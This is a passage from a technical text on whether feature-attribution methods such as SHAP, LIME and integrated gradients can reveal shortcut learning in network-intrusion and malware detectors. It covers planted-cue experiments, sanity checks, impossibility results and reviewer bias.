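A disagreement like this can also occur when both methods are right. Suppose the laboratory detector subtracts 5 points when a rare flag u is 1, and u is 0 in both the explained flow and every flow in SHAP's background sample. SHAP assigns no attribution to u. VoTE-XAI includes u = 0 in every explanation, because with u = 1 the score could be at most 1 and the alarm would disappear. SHAP shows how the flow differs from the background, while VoTE-XAI shows what the verdict depends on across all possible values, which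 may include combinations that no network can produce.

Both methods ranked the flow sequence number, Seq, at or near the top on 5G-NIDD. Its mean SHAP value ranged from 3.1 to 4.3 across attack types, and it appeared in every minimal explanation for all but one type, a scan, where it appeared in 85%. This is good evidence that the detector uses Seq. Seq is a shortcut if it reflects the order in which the experimenters recorded the flows, but agreement between the methods cannot establish whether it does.

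### Planting a cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created models with known shortcuts, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network learns it, so they measured reliance directly. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, then measured what share switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if, for every cue, fewer than 10% switched.

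They then applied four attribution methods to both kinds of network. The correct explanation for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. A normal network ignores the tag, so its explanation should not resemble this at all. The table gives each explanation's similarity to the tag-only picture, where 1 means identical. The first number in each cell is for the network that relies on the tag, and the second is for the normal network.

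| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag almost as strongly in networks that ignored it as in networks that used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted it more strongly in the networks that ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network used it. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the auditor knew what to look for.

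These similarities are not error rates, so they can't be used to estimate how many shortcuts an audit would find. They also come from images, where a conspicuous tag may receive high attribution simply because it has sharp edges. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for other types of data.

### Cues the auditor does not suspect

An auditor who doesn't suspect hospital tags may inspect only images without them. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' explanations for clean images. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so its explanations gave little sign that one network was defective. For the other methods, it was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or slightly above weak on their scale.

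They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. The low similarities show that the explanations differed, but the explanations for two networks trained from different random starting points may differ as much even when neither network relies on a cue. An auditor also usually has only one network, with no clean version for comparison.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad attributions, a measure of how strongly a class depends on a user-specified concept, or a list of the most influential training images.

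| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The table shows median ratings. Only people who had both the warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call attribution ineffective when people use it. That is slightly too harsh, since SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning, but a neutral rating would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

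Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from, then tested it on explanations from networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

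With integrated gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of pictures and 99% to 100% accurate on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate with clean pictures from classes unrelated to the cue, whose explanations had no sign a person would notice.

This shows that the explanations contained information about how the networks were trained. It doesn't provide a way to find unknown cues, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that Cardozo and colleagues had already labelled. The near-perfect results on unrelated classes may also mean that the classifier detected some other effect of training on altered pictures.

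### What a planted-cue test on traffic would look like

El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran a related test on intrusion data without planting anything in the training data. They altered test flows with an adversarial attack, corrected any rule violations, and checked whether the explanation identified the altered features. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases and had one in its top three in 20.0%. Restricting LIME to rows that satisfy the rules raised these figures to 15.2% and 38.4%. Both are still low, but the detector may not weigh an altered feature heavily, so some of the misses may be correct.

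The design of Adebayo and colleagues carries over to flow records fairly easily:

1. Choose a field that is uninformative in the data, such as a time-to-live value, and set it to one fixed value in most of the attack flows used for training.
2. Train a detector. Train a control detector on data in which the same value appears equally often in both classes.
3. Give benign test flows the planted value and count the new alarms. Keep the first detector only if there are many, and the control only if there are almost none.
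4. Compute the global ranking for both detectors and record the position of the planted field.
5. Repeat with other fields, other random starts and weaker cues.

An auditor can estimate how often the audit would find the shortcut from the share of cue-reliant detectors in which the field ranks in, say, the top five. The same share among the controls estimates the false alarm rate. The test needs many detectors, because even if the audit found the cue in all of 20 cue-reliant detectors, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 83%.

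The planted cue should also appear in several columns, as real artifacts usually do. In the earlier detector with four identical port columns, attribution ranked the uninformative duration above each of them, even though giving a benign flow the laboratory's port range always triggers an alarm. A test with a single planted column would overstate how well attribution finds shortcuts.

### Randomising the weights

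In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed an easier check that needs no planted cue. The auditor replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the attributions again. The random network has learned nothing about attacks, so if the attributions stay the same, they can't have reflected what the trained network learned. In another version, which also works for decision trees, the auditor compares the attributions with those from a second model trained on shuffled labels. In the 2018 experiments, the attributions from guided backpropagation changed little when the researchers randomised a network's upper layers.

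In the laboratory example, changing the detector's weights from 3, 1 and 2 to −1, 2 and 1 turns it into −p + 2d + pd. For the long attack flow, the Shapley values change from 4 for p and 2 for d to −0.5 and 2.5, so they pass the test because they change with the weights. A method that only ranked columns by their correlation with the label would put the port first both times, so it would fail.

With yes-or-no features and an all-zero reference, every feature that an Android app lacks gets zero credit both before and after randomisation. Comparing all of DREBIN's thousands of features would therefore show near-perfect agreement even for a good method, so the auditor should compare only the features the app has.

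Passing is a low bar. It shows that the attributions respond to the weights, but they could still respond wrongly.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor sees only the attribution and must decide whether the model's output near an input changes with a given feature.

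Their theorem covers every method with two properties. One is the sum property. The other is linearity, which in their definition means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around the input, and the reference inputs include values outside the part of that interval the auditor asks about.
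- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units satisfy this, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, someone who guesses at random and reports a dependence 70% of the time will catch 70% of real dependences and raise false alarms in 70% of the cases where there is no dependence.

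Suppose a detector with output f has one feature, a flow's start time t in hours, with t = 10 for the explained flow and t = 0 for the reference. SHAP and integrated gradients must both attribute f(10) − f(0) to t, because attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs and t is the only feature.

| Detector | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 9 | Score at t = 10 | Score at t = 11 | Share of t |
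|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Detectors A and B have the same attribution, but moving the flow by an hour changes only B's score. In detector C, t has zero attribution, although the same move changes the score by 4 points. The shares are correct as comparisons with t = 0, but they don't measure how the score changes near t = 10.

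The theorem does not cover yes-or-no features, which have no values in between, but similar failures can still occur when such features interact. Suppose a detector scores a short flow 0 if it comes from an ordinary port and −3 if it comes from the laboratory's range. It scores a long flow 1 from an ordinary port and 4 from the laboratory's range. Switching from an ordinary port to the laboratory's range therefore changes the score by −3 for a short flow and by 3 for a long one. The port's Shapley value for the long flow from the laboratory's range is the average of these changes, which is zero. Yet switching that flow to an ordinary port lowers its score from 4 to 1 and cancels the alarm.

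The theorem has limited practical relevance to shortcut audits. It describes the worst model in a large set, and training may rarely produce such models. It also concerns the explanation of a single input, while a global ranking combines explanations of thousands. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer the worst-case objection by reporting failures on average over random polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

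#### Direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a solution, which is to define the question and test the model on it directly. An auditor who wants to know whether the start time affects verdicts can change it in many flows and count how many verdicts change. If the start time decides the verdict for 5% of flows, and the replacement times would change those verdicts, a test on 100 random flows has only a 0.6% chance of finding no such flow.

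For a fast detector, such tests are practical even when no particular feature is suspected. Trying ten replacement values for each of 81 features in 1,000 flows takes 810,000 runs. The same test on all 3,240 pairs of features takes about 32 million, and testing larger groups of substitute features would take too many runs. Testing every position would also be impractical for a detector that reads a million bytes. Attribution is still useful there for suggesting which positions to test with direct queries.

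### When methods disagree

Auditors often run several attribution methods and hope the results match. Warnecke and colleagues found that the top ten features differed considerably between methods, and on VulDeePecker no two methods gave the same ten. The 25.5% disagreement between SHAP and LIME on CTU-13 and the shifting rankings reported by Subasi and colleagues fit this pattern.

Some reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from comparing different detectors. El-Mahmoud and colleagues isolated the effect of the method by applying LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on NSL-KDD. The correlation between the two feature rankings was −0.137, slightly below the zero expected for unrelated rankings.

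Taking a vote among the methods would not solve this, because methods that share a reference input can miss the same features, and a method in the minority may be the only one suited to the auditor's question. A feature that ranks high under only one method is still worth testing directly. Dropping such features would make the audit miss more shortcuts, and a missed shortcut is much worse than an extra test.

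An auditor without access to a network's internals can also train a copy on the network's outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with LRP. The copies' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. The Drebin+ copies agreed more with one another, at about 85%. Several copies can therefore agree on an explanation that is wrong for the original detector.

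A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods, so a harmless-looking ranking from an untrusted vendor proves little.

### Plausible shortcuts and odd evidence

Even a perfectly faithful ranking leaves the auditor to decide which features are spurious, and people can get this wrong in both directions.

In Mimicus+, the two features that contributed most to a "malicious" classification were counts of JavaScript elements. An expert would accept these features because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript. In this collection, 88% of malicious files contained JavaScript, but only 6% of benign files did. The 6% depends on which benign documents the collectors happened to choose. At a company whose forms use JavaScript, the same rule could flag ordinary paperwork. The device ID call in Liu and colleagues' Android study was a similar case.

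The trailer count that Warnecke and colleagues dismissed as an artifact may be a legitimate feature. The PDF format lets software save changes by appending them to the file with a new trailer, so an attacker who adds a script to an existing document could leave an extra trailer. Coull and Gardner's zero checksum also looks meaningless to anyone who doesn't know how malware authors build their files.

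People can also interpret a feature using information the model never receives. Warnecke and colleagues warned in 2019 that an analyst who sees VulDeePecker's number tokens highlighted may take them for buffer sizes, although the network has no access to the sizes. The 2022 pitfall survey, which shares several authors with that study, still connected the same tokens to buffer sizes.

An audit team can use the planted-cue design to test how well its reviewers recognize shortcuts. Reviewers would receive feature rankings from detectors with and without a planted shortcut, in random order and without being told which is which. They would then mark the features they consider spurious. Before seeing the rankings, they should write down which features they expect a sound detector to use, because almost any feature is easy to justify once it is at the top of a list.
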